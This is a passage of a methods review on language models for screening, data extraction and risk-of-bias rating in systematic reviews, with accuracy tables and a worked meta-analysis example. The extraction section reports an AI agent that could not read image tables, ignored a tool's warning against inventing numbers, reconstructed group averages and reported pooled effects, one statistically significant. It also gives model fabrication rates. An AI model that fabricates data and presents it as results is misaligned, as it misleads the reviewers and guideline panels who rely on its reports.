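The most accurate model lost 63% of the relevant articles, while GPT-4o lost 6% with a much lower accuracy. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for the rarity of relevant articles. With TP and FN for relevant articles kept and missed, and TN and FP for irrelevant articles rejected and kept, it is

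MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

An MCC of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect. The MCC treats both kinds of error alike, so here it gives a higher score to a model that missed 44% of the evidence. Madeyski and colleagues therefore multiply TP and FN by a weight, usually 10, before applying the formula. The weighted version gives a higher score to GPT-4o. It also penalises GPT-4.1 nano, which missed even fewer articles but kept almost everything.

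They admit they have no independent reason for choosing 10. They also point out that missing a rigorous study matters more than missing a poor one, a difference that counting articles can't capture. I would add that the size of a missed trial also matters for a guideline panel.

The choice of measure also affects the prompts. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening* illustrates this with 515 prompts tried on four reviews.

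*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports that the prompts with the highest F1 score, which weights precision and sensitivity equally, found only 72% of the eligible studies.

Madeyski and colleagues recommend that a team test a model on a random sample of the records before using it in a real review. They say the team should decide in advance how much evidence it can accept losing, and revise the prompts or return to human screening if the model loses more. They also recommend that a person review any record the model cannot classify. The rarity of eligible studies limits this test too. In the anhedonia review, about one baseline record in 200 was eligible, so a random sample of 500 would contain two or three such records.

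### When the question, the vocabulary or the model changes

Before language models, Cochrane automated the simpler decision of whether a record reports a randomised trial. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, trained a classifier on 280,620 records that volunteers had labelled, then used a separate collection to set a cut-off that would find 99% of trials. The classifier retrieved 43,783 of 44,007 trials from existing Cochrane reviews, or 99.5%. That figure excludes trials with missing or very short abstracts, which Cochrane sends to volunteers. When those trials are included, the classifier finds 94%.

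Cochrane could test the classifier on so many trials because thousands of reviews use the same question about study design. The anhedonia team's eight questions apply to one review, so only that review's eligible studies can test them directly. Even Cochrane's classifier missed older trials more often than newer ones, perhaps because the older abstracts described the methods less clearly.

New drugs and new terms appear over the life of a living review. Homiar and colleagues call this concept or scope drift and have not yet tested its effect. A prompt that names phenelzine and imipramine doesn't help with a compound that has only a code number, and the model may have no information about a drug that became public after its training. The panel may also change the question, for instance by admitting trials without a placebo group. The team then has to screen the rejected records again, because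 some may now be eligible. With a language model, this takes much less work than it used to.

The model is the least stable part of an automated screening process, and a prompt that suits one version may not suit the next. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts with different degrees of bias towards inclusion. GPT-4o balanced sensitivity and specificity best with the most extreme bias, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 did so with none. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), sensitivity was 67.5% with Llama 3.3 and 80% with Llama 4 Scout on the same sample, but a team can't assume that a newer model will always do better.

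A sensible precaution is to keep a fixed test set of every eligible study found so far and some difficult exclusions, and to run the screening again on it whenever the model or prompt changes. If the old model is still available, the team can also run both models on the latest search and read the records on which they differ. The test set can become easier over time, though, because later models may have seen the answers during training. Homiar and colleagues, for example, have put their data online, as good practice requires. Testing the model on new studies that people have screened without its help reduces this problem.

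### Finding what the model would reject

The simplest safeguard is to bias the model towards inclusion. Sanghera and colleagues did this through the wording of the prompt, and with a strong bias GPT-3.5 found every eligible record in a sample of 800 from 23 Cochrane reviews. However, this leaves reviewers with more records to read. When the researchers ran five models on nearly 120,000 records, precision fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%, mainly because eligible records were much rarer than in the sample.

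Grading abstracts by relevance gives a team more control than a yes-or-no decision. The scoping review *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* used Claude to sort abstracts into five levels. A reviewer read only the titles of records at levels 2 and 3, and the whole abstract at levels 4 and 5. A team using grades can lower the cut-off if a test shows that eligible studies are being graded too low.

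Another approach is to use several models. If a record is kept whenever at least one of two models includes it, a relevant study is lost only when both wrongly exclude it. Two models that each miss 5% of relevant studies would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but models often fail on the same records. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accept an automated decision only when ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all agree. People can settle the remaining cases.

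Disagreements between a model and a human reviewer can also reveal screening errors, but resolving them can take a lot of expert time. In Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues' *CARF* (2026), a study of screening for research on causes of death, a model flagged 11 of 14 known human errors. Its decisions also differed from the reviewers' on about 40% of 5,263 records, and experts had to recheck all of those.

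Citation checks don't depend on the screening model. Reviewers search the reference lists of included studies, and later articles that cite those studies, for trials that the search or screening missed. Thomas and colleagues expected such checks to recover some of the trials their classifier missed. In a living review, these checks find recent trials late, because a trial published last month appears in few reference lists. A study missed in one update may not be found until several updates later.

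Statistical stopping rules are suited to screening in which a program ranks the records and people read from the top. The team stops when a random sample of the unread records makes it unlikely that more than a chosen share of the eligible studies remains. Suppose a team wants to find at least 95% of the eligible studies, and has found 20 with 1,000 records left to read. It can miss one study but not two. To rule out two with 95% confidence, it would have to read about 780 of the 1,000 records, chosen at random, and find no eligible studies. If it had found only two studies so far, it could not miss even one, and would have to read 950. Such rules can save a lot of work in a large first search but very little in a small update.

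### Routine use in guideline work

So far, few reports describe living reviews that routinely rely on language models for screening. Song and colleagues (2026) surveyed automation in living evidence synthesis and found that trained classifiers were among the most common tools. At a 2026 workshop described in NHMRC's *AI in Guidelines*, Australian guideline developers said they already used AI in parts of their work and considered it suitable for screening support and for monitoring new evidence.

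The most detailed account of regular use comes from Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, though it concerns reviews for national guidelines rather than small living updates. *Audited large language model triage for systematic review screening* (2026) describes how researchers tested ten models on 419 Cochrane reviews and chose a pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1. On 133 further reviews with topics close to the planned guidelines, the pair had a mean sensitivity of 96.7%. The researchers then locked both models and used them in 24 reviews for two guideline programmes.

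The pair rejected 63,858 of 74,679 records and cut the estimated effort of first-pass screening from 415 person-days to 34. The auditors checked a random sample of 600 rejected records from the migraine and dementia programmes and confirmed no missed study. By the same rule of thumb as before, there could still be up to about 320 eligible records among all those rejected, or 13 per review. The auditors made their final decisions after unblinding, so knowing the models' verdicts may have influenced them.

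The audit also tested human reviewers. Of 680 records, 38 were finally judged worth keeping. The models had flagged all 38, while the reviewers' blinded consensus had missed seven.

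## Data extraction checked by humans in six ongoing reviews

Data extraction follows screening. The developers of otto-SR reported that their system extracted data better than people did, but they tested it on reviews that others had already finished. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested a more cautious arrangement, in which Claude extracts the data and a person verifies them. They ran the test as a study within reviews, an experiment on review methods conducted inside ongoing reviews. Nobody had extracted the data before, so neither team could adjust its work to known answers.

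### Two teams and three adjudicators

Gartlehner (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a set of slides, describes the procedure. The review team defined the items to extract, and two teams then worked separately on the same articles:

1. In the human-only team, one investigator extracted the data and another checked them for completeness and accuracy.
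2. In the AI-assisted team, people wrote the prompts, Claude extracted the data, and a human investigator checked them in the same way.
3. An adjudicator who did not know which team had produced which data compared the two sets. Where they differed, the adjudicator went back to the article, decided who was wrong and graded the error.
4. A second adjudicator reviewed every discrepancy, and a third settled disagreements between the first two.

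The model therefore replaced one of two people. When the human team was wrong, the adjudicators corrected the reference standard, so human errors counted as well as the model's, unlike in most earlier chatbot studies.

The six reviews differed greatly in size. In a later talk with the same title, Gartlehner (2025) shows that the seven studies of behavioural counselling supplied more than a third of all the data.

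| Review topic | Studies | Data items | Median minutes per study, human-only | Median minutes per study, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting programmes to prevent mental disorders in children into practice | 11 | 891 | 173 | 101 |
| Care of bereaved people | 20 | 1,337 | 111 | 83 |
| Preventing tobacco use in young people | 7 | 292 | 113 | 45 |
| Preventing hospital-acquired infections | 10 | 1,797 | 111 | 85 |
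| Nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery | 8 | 1,759 | 60 | 85 |
| Counselling to prevent cardiovascular disease | 7 | 3,265 | 184 | 106 |
| All | 63 | 9,341 | 125 | 84 |

The AI-assisted team saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about a third of the extraction time. It was slower in the review of nerve blocks, where the human team was unusually quick. Gartlehner and colleagues had trouble recording time consistently, so the differences between reviews may not mean much.

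### Slightly fewer errors, about as many serious ones

| Measure | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items incorrect | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |

(The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gave 98.9% as the precision of the AI-assisted method.)

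An average study had 148 items. At these rates, the AI-assisted team got about 13 of them wrong and the human-only team about 16. Both teams left about four major errors in each study, meaning errors that could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected, so the AI-assisted team's advantage was mostly in less serious errors. For a guideline panel, it may matter more that neither procedure eliminated major errors, even though a second person had checked everything.

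The two teams recorded the same facts for 77.2% of the items, ignoring differences in wording. They disagreed on the other 22.8%, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so for at least 2.8% of the items, or about 260, they gave different answers and neither was wrong. Gartlehner attributes such cases to vague definitions. For example, one team extracted intention-to-treat results, which count participants in the group to which the trial assigned them, while the other extracted per-protocol results, which count only those who followed the treatment as planned. The review team had to say which result it wanted, because more careful reading would not have resolved the difference.

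The difference between the 9% and 11% error rates is less certain than it looks. The 9,341 items are not independent, because a misunderstood definition can make the same item wrong in every study of a review. Yet the published confidence interval for the AI-assisted team's accuracy, 90.4% to 91.6%, is about as wide as independent items would give. In the first two reviews to finish, the error rate also depended much more on the topic than on the method. It was 5.5% with AI and 6.5% without in the review of prevention programmes for children, and 13.6% with AI and 15.4% without in the bereavement review.

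### What the study could not test

Gartlehner and colleagues scored Claude's output only after a person had checked it. Their results don't show how many errors Claude made, how many the verifier corrected, or whether the verifier introduced new ones, so a team that drops the verifier can't assume it will still reach the 91%.

The team also used models several generations behind current ones (Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and a newer model would probably leave the verifier less to correct. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that grading the errors was partly subjective. The line between major and minor errors matters a great deal because the two methods were almost equal on major ones. The adjudicators went back to the articles where the two teams disagreed, so a mistake that both teams made could pass as correct. Such mistakes are most likely where an article is confusing.

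*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), posted in June, is a protocol for a study now under way that repeats the comparison with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 trials in children. The researchers will rerun some extractions after a week and after a month to see whether the answers change. They will also give the model a sample of its own raw extractions, some correct and some wrong, and ask it to find the mistakes, which would directly test whether software can do the verifier's job. The study will not check items on which both teams agree, so it too will miss errors they share.

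### Values left out, misplaced or invented

The 2025 slides break the errors down by kind, as a share of all items.

| Kind of error | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data put in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Omissions were the most common error for both teams, as in other tests of language models. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, found that their tool's most frequent mistake was to answer "not specified" when the article contained the information. This often happened when the article gave only a p-value and the reviewers wanted an effect size.

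A verifier can check a recorded number by looking it up in the article, but to catch an omission they have to search the whole article for a result that may not be there. Overlooking a result can remove a trial from the meta-analysis of that outcome. If the model mostly overlooks awkwardly reported results, such as non-significant ones mentioned only in passing, the remaining trials will make the treatment look better than it is.

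A misplaced number is real but belongs to another group, time point or analysis. Sercombe and colleagues' tool sometimes gave the number of participants at the start of a study as the number at follow-up. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) found that models did moderately well when asked for a single property but almost never extracted the variables, their roles, the statistical method and the effect size together. The failures included role reversals. In a drug trial, swapping the treatment and placebo groups would make a benefit look like a harm.

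MetaRigor, an automated system from Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a result by its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis. If any of these is wrong, a correct number is still the wrong result. A kidney stone trial, for example, might report new stones after one year and after three, both for everyone randomised and for those who finished the treatment, which makes four candidate results for one cell of the table. MetaRigor first lists the results the article reports, with their conditions, and then looks for the one that matches the protocol. If it can't find a single match, it leaves the ambiguity for someone to resolve. Its F1 score for delivering complete results was 86%.

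Fabrication was the only kind of error more common with AI. About 75 fabricated items, or eight in a thousand, remained after a person had checked the data, which is more than one per study. The human-only team had about 47, so people also record values that the article does not support.

A model is most likely to make up data when the article doesn't contain what the reviewers want. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) asked the model 22 questions about each of 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls. Two researchers did this in separate sessions, producing 484 answers. The model answered 92.4% correctly and gave false information in 5.2%. False answers were more common for items the trial had not reported. The two sessions agreed on 77.2% of those items, compared with 98.2% of the items the trial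 did report. To prevent made-up answers, the researchers first asked whether the trial had collected the data, but the model still made some up.

Their conclusion that ChatGPT-4o can replace a second reviewer depends on a preset threshold of at least 80% correct and under 10% false. An overall threshold suits well-reported trials, but in a review of older or poorly reported studies, where more items are missing, the same model would probably invent more data. The difference between the two sessions suggests an easy precaution, asking the model twice and having a person check every item where its answers differ.

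An invented value can look like a finding once it enters the analysis. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself) working on a meta-analysis of weight gain. The agent could not read one source's numbers because they were in tables stored as images, and the tool it used to open the page returned a warning against making them up. It still "reconstructed" group averages from text fragments and assumed starting values, then pooled them and reported effect sizes with confidence intervals. One result was statistically significant (p = 0.047). The paper calls this kind of failure rare, and the agent did label the step as a reconstruction.

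Newer models seem to make up less information. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro neither invented nor distorted anything in 75 answers, though they did leave things out. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to rejected records, the true rate of invention could still be as high as 4%. A better test would include many questions that the articles do not answer. In Gartlehner's first trial of Claude 2, on ten articles, only three of the 160 items were of this kind. Claude reported all three as missing, but it also made up data for one treatment group.

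### Why the scores differ so much

Published accuracy figures for data extraction range from under 50% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the testers asked for and how they marked the answers.

Background facts are easier to extract than results. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested three 2024 models on 36 studies from the evidence for Japan's sepsis guideline and ran each extraction three times.

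| Model | Background items without error | Outcome items without error | Outcome answers consistent across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% | 65.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% | 56.9% |

The marking somewhat exaggerates the gap between background and outcome items, because Oami and colleagues counted a background item as error-free if about 80% of the information was right, but an outcome item only if its numbers had no problems. Even so, a meta-analysis depends on the outcome data, and the models' answers to the outcome questions often changed between sessions.

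At the other extreme, a perfect score may only mean that the task was easy. *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”* (Challener and O'Horo, 2026) criticises a trial that reported 100% accuracy for a tool built on OpenAI's o3. The tool read the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled in seven fields, such as theme, time and place. A reader could have filled in all seven from the abstract, and none required an effect estimate or a denominator.

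The pattern has exceptions. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, repeated a review of the economic burden of pancreatic cancer with the AI features of Nested Knowledge, a commercial review platform. The tool extracted an average of 72.9% of each study's items correctly (range 58% to 88%). It recorded 13% wrongly, missed 8% and left 5% incomplete, but its output contained no fabricated data. About a quarter of cost items had wrong values, the most of any category. Yet accuracy was lowest, at 63%, for study characteristics, which are usually the easiest items to extract. These figures are for the tool's uncorrected output, so they are not comparable with the 91% for Claude and a verifier together.

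Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini on 58 trials from six meta-analyses. The data the models extracted were usually correct, but they missed a great deal. For statistical results, sensitivity ranged from 21% to 76%, depending on the model and the prompt. Prompts that named the outcomes each meta-analysis needed raised sensitivity by up to 15 percentage points, while asking a model to review its own answers helped very little. Li and colleagues recommend matching the level of automation to the type of data, with people checking complex statistical results most closely. Gemini, one of the models tested, also marked the answers, but human reviewers agreed with 96% of its marks in a blinded sample of 900.

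Asking a model again for data it did not find can make extraction less accurate. The developers of an open-source system for a review of insomnia therapy asked for four variables at a time, then asked again about each one the model had not found. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 96% on ten well-reported trials, but lowered it from 72% to 55% on the insomnia trials, because the model now filled in nearly every cell that should have stayed empty. The ten trials had few empty cells, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. With the same prompts, switching from GPT-4o to the newer o3 raised the share of correct answers on five recent insomnia trials from 62% to 75%.

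The definition of a correct answer can have an even larger effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, GPT-5.2 matched the experts' answers exactly in 46.5% of fields and Gemini 3 Pro in 56.4%. The four models tested got around 90% of simple categories right, but at most 15.5% of the fields that required clinical judgement or information from several sections. All four scored zero on one important field because they wrote the same kind of information in a different form from the experts.

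Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, tested the same two models on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. They accepted any wording with the correct meaning, and each model got about 85% of the 384 fields fully right. The articles and questions also differed between the tests, so scoring explains only part of the difference in results, but the same model can evidently do poorly in one test and well in another.

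Vivekanantha and colleagues propose running both models and having a person verify the result. They report that at least one model was fully correct in 95% of fields, but their breakdown adds up to 339 fields, or 88%. In 24 fields, one model was right and the other was wrong or incomplete, and comparing their answers would reveal most of these. In another 43 fields, both were wrong or both were incomplete, and a reviewer who looked only at disagreements could miss many of those.

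The AI-assisted team in the six reviews had a precision of 99.2%, although more than 3% of all items were misplaced, miscalculated or fabricated. Both figures can be right only if most wrong values were counted as missed values, which lower sensitivity rather than precision. The protocol for the Claude Sonnet 4.6 study defines its measures this way. Readers will trust the table too much if they take 99% precision to mean that 99 of every 100 recorded numbers are correct.

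### How one wrong entry changes a pooled result

An error rate counts every item equally, but some items affect the result of a meta-analysis more than others. Suppose three trials measure pain on the same scale, with 100 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between treatment and placebo, where a higher number means more relief, is 0 points in trials A and B and 3 points in trial C.

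A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that all three trials estimate the same true effect. It weights each trial by 1 divided by the variance of its difference. Here that variance is 10²/100 + 10²/100 = 2, so every trial has a weight of 0.5 and the pooled difference is the plain average, 1.0. Its standard error is 1/√1.5, or 0.82, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 2.6. Because this interval includes zero, the trials have not shown that the treatment works.

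Suppose the article on trial C gives the standard error of each group's average, 10/√100 = 1, and the extractor enters this as the standard deviation. The variance of trial C's difference becomes 1²/100 + 1²/100 = 0.02, and the trial's weight becomes 50.

| | Difference | Share of weight, correct data | Share of weight, wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 0 | 33% | 1% |
| Trial B | 0 | 33% | 1% |
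| Trial C | 3 | 33% | 98% |
| Pooled difference (95% interval) | | 1.0 (−0.6 to 2.6) | 2.9 (2.7 to 3.2) |

Trial C now accounts for almost all of the pooled result. If the guideline panel had set 2 points as the smallest worthwhile benefit, the whole interval would be above it, and reviewers would see no reason to rate down the certainty for imprecision. The extractor has entered only two wrong numbers out of 148 items, one for each group. That error rate of 1.4% is far lower than either team's in the six reviews.

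A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, limits how much the error changes the pooled estimate. With the most common method, the correct data give 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) and the wrong entry gives 1.3 (−1.1 to 3.7). But the error also makes the trial results look inconsistent. I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, rises from 33% to 77%, so reviewers might rate down the evidence because of an inconsistency that a typing mistake created.

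A verifier who only checks that the number appears in the article will find a 1 next to each average and approve it. To catch the mistake, they have to read the label in the table or notice that patients in trial C apparently varied a tenth as much as patients in the other two. Ordinary software can make that comparison for every trial in a review and flag any trial with an implausibly large share of the weight.

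Comparing two independent extractions also helps catch errors. In the ten-article test of Claude 2, it exposed 21 minor errors in the human reference data, including a standard deviation recorded as 1.1 instead of 11.1. That number described how long patients in one group had been ill, so it could not affect a pooled result. The same error in one group's outcome data would have roughly doubled the trial's weight in the pooled result.

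## Judging risk of bias: language models compared with Cochrane reviewers

An extractor can copy every number from a trial correctly even if the trial is biased. Reviewers therefore judge each trial's risk of bias separately, and they often have to base that judgement on what the article leaves out.

### From signalling questions to an overall rating

For randomised trials, Cochrane recommends RoB 2, the 2019 revision of its risk-of-bias tool. Reviewers apply it to one result at a time, so a trial may have a low risk of bias for its result on deaths and a high risk for its result on pain. They assess five domains: the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result.

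In each domain, reviewers answer signalling questions with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. For randomisation, they ask whether the sequence was random, whether the staff enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment, and whether the groups differed at the start in ways that suggest a problem with the randomisation. An algorithm converts the answers into a domain rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is low only if all five domains are low, and it is high if any domain is high.

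Many risk-of-bias answers depend on inference. Suppose an article on a kidney stone trial mentions a computer-generated sequence but not who held the list. A strict reader answers "no information" about allocation concealment, which leads to a rating of "some concerns". Another reader notices that a central telephone service assigned the patients and infers that clinic staff could not see the list. Others trust the investigators to have concealed it. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) quotes a Cochrane review that accepted a trial with no description of concealment because an experienced investigator had run it and probably omitted the details to save words.

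### Claude 2 and 100 trials

*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 2's RoB 2 ratings of 100 trials with those in 78 Cochrane reviews. The tests took place in February 2024, and Claude 2 is now many generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. However, the paper includes enough detail to show how such a comparison can mislead.

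The researchers gave Claude the article and, where one existed, a condensed protocol or registry entry. Each domain had its own prompt, with instructions from the official guidance. The prompts did not name RoB 2, to reduce the chance that Claude would recall published ratings. They ran everything three times and used the most frequent answer.

| Domain | Claude agreed with Cochrane | Share with Cochrane's most common rating | Weighted kappa | High-risk ratings, Cochrane | High-risk ratings, Claude |
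|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 65% | 69% | 0.11 | 5 | 0 |
| Deviations from treatment | 63% | 68% | 0.12 | 6 | 0 |
| Missing data | 70% | 88% | 0.31 | 7 | 2 |
| Outcome measurement | 71% | 79% | 0.15 | 6 | 1 |
| Selective reporting | 58% | 66% | 0.10 | 4 | 1 |
| Overall | 41% | 42% | 0.22 | 22 | 4 |

Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance. The third column shows the score from always choosing Cochrane's most common rating, without using the article. This method would have scored higher than Claude in every row, but it would have missed every high-risk trial. Of the 22 trials that Cochrane authors rated high-risk overall, Claude rated only one as high risk, 17 as some concerns and four as low risk.

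In 18 domain ratings, Claude and the Cochrane reviewers gave opposite judgments, one low risk and the other high. The researchers rechecked the trial reports and agreed with Cochrane in six cases and with Claude in none. They would have chosen "some concerns" in the other 12, so the Cochrane ratings were also open to dispute. One of Claude's clear errors concerned a trial of telephone health coaching. Claude put the missing data below 5%, although follow-up was 82.7% in the coaching group and 96.2% under usual care. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers tried a month later, agreed with Cochrane on 45% of the overall ratings.

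### The exchange of letters

In a letter to *Research Synthesis Methods*, the journal that published the study, a reader objected that the comparison was unfair. Cochrane authors could consult full protocols, supplements and other reports of a trial, while Claude had only the article and a condensed document. The researchers conceded a slight imbalance but replied that collecting every document for 100 trials was not feasible, and that they had condensed the protocols because Claude struggled with long ones.

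The difference in information probably explains only some of the disagreement. Claude often treated allocation as concealed when Cochrane authors had criticised the lack of information about it, whereas a reader who knows less should be more cautious. Agreement was also about the same for the 16 trials with no protocol or registry entry to condense, though that is too few trials to be conclusive.

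The letter also questioned the reference standard because people who use RoB 2 often disagree. The researchers had already acknowledged this and agreed that an expert panel could provide a better standard, at a higher cost.

A third suggestion was to use the model for a first pass and have people examine what it flags. The researchers had not tested this, but their counts give a rough idea of the result. If people had checked every trial that Claude did not rate as low risk, they would have read 61 of the 100 trials, including 18 of the 22 at high risk. A random 61 would have included about 13, so Claude's ratings were somewhat useful, but four high-risk trials would still have gone unchecked.

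### Later models: too lenient or too strict

Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, used ChatGPT-4o to assess 84 trials with RoB 2 and reported a sensitivity of 53% for high-risk trials. But the article's own table of counts gives a sensitivity of 78%, because ChatGPT identified 21 of the 27 trials that Cochrane reviewers rated high-risk. ChatGPT rated 40 trials high-risk in all, so 53% is its precision (21 of 40). The article appears to have swapped the two measures. The result may not apply widely, because 60 of the 84 trials came from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease.

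In another test of the same model, *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) gave it only the methods sections of 75 trials and used the older version of Cochrane's tool. ChatGPT found 28 of 53 high-risk trials, a sensitivity of 53%, and rated 12 of the others low.

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on 50 trials in spring 2025. The reference standard was a new panel of three people who did not know the published ratings.

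| Study | Model | High-risk trials by the reference standard | Of these, model found | Other trials the model rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 22 of 100 | 1 (5%) | 3 |
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 53 of 75 | 28 (53%) | 2 |
| Taneri | ChatGPT-4o | 27 of 84 | 21 (78%) | 19 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | 11 of 50 | 5 (45%) | 12 |

Claude 2 was too lenient, while o3 was stricter than the panel but still missed more than half of the panel's 11 high-risk trials. The original review authors also found only five of them, but raised one false alarm compared with o3's 12. Gandhi and colleagues suspect o3 was stricter because their prompt told it to rely strictly on reported information. Although o3 could search the web for registry entries, it seems to have marked trials down for incomplete reporting that the panel resolved by checking the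 registry.

Models also tend to look for particular words. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) examined 74 disagreements between o3-mini-high and Cochrane reviewers. In 55 of them, the model had found the same facts but judged them differently. For example, when an article described "centralized randomization" without using the word "concealment", the model chose "some concerns" where the reviewers inferred low risk. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025), which tested four models on studies of diagnostic tests, found the opposite mistake. When an article did not report the time between the two tests being compared, models sometimes rated the risk as low, although the correct answer was "unclear".

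In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 83% of the RoB 2 signalling questions correctly but sometimes ignored the RoB 2 algorithm when it rated a domain. One possible remedy is to have the model answer only the questions and let ordinary software apply the algorithm. In 20 trials assessed for the effect of following the treatment, this raised accuracy from 55% to 95% in the domain covering deviations from treatment. But the human panel had rated 19 of those 20 trials high-risk, so a program that always answered "high" would also have scored 95%. For the more common question, the effect of being assigned to a treatment, accuracy in the same domain rose only from 65% to 67.5%.

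One wrong answer can also lead to another. When Claude miscounted the participants who had been randomised or had finished the trial, it then misjudged whether the missing data could have biased the result.

### Giving the same answer twice

A model can give the same wrong rating every time. In 2026 Wang, Murad and Rajjo tested repeatability and accuracy separately on 171 non-randomised studies, using ROBINS-I, which covers problems such as confounding, where the groups differ in ways that affect the outcome. They included only studies on which two human teams had agreed, and ran Claude, Gemini and GPT twice on each.

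Claude's two runs agreed on 79.5% to 98% of studies, depending on the domain, but its ratings matched the human reviewers' on only 14.4% to 68.5%. Gemini was about as consistent between runs and had the highest overall agreement with the human reviewers, at 40% of studies, while GPT matched them on 23%. These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers measured it only where a model's two runs had agreed.

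Running the model again on the same trials is a poor substitute for a human check. It can expose answers that vary at random, but not a consistent error, such as always assuming that a trial's methods were sound when the report doesn't describe them.

### Why agreement scores conflict

Suppose two raters each judge 100 trials as low or high risk. They both rate the same 90 trials low, and each rates a different five of the remaining ten high. They agree on 90% of the trials, even though they never agree that a trial is high risk.

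Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Each rater judges 95% of trials to be at low risk of bias and 5% at high risk. If they assigned these ratings at random, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of trials. Their observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

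Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but defines chance agreement differently. With two categories, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of trials rated high. Here that is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. By the usual labels, this is almost perfect agreement, even though kappa for the same ratings indicates poor agreement.

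The conflict disappears when the two ratings are equally common. The last column below assumes that the raters agree on 45 low-risk and 45 high-risk trials and disagree on ten, five in each direction.

| Question | Measure | Few high-risk trials | Half high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do the raters give the same answer? | Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Do they pick out the same trials more often than their own habits would produce? | Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
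| How well do they agree, if a rare category should not count against them? | Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| How many of one rater's high-risk trials does the other find? | Sensitivity | 0% | 90% |

AC1 is useful for checking rater consistency when nearly all trials fall into one category. Kappa is better for checking whether raters can tell trials apart, but its values can't be compared freely between samples with different shares of high-risk trials. A guideline panel mostly needs to know the sensitivity for high-risk trials and the number of false alarms. The "high agreement" that otto-SR's developers reported for risk of bias provides neither figure.

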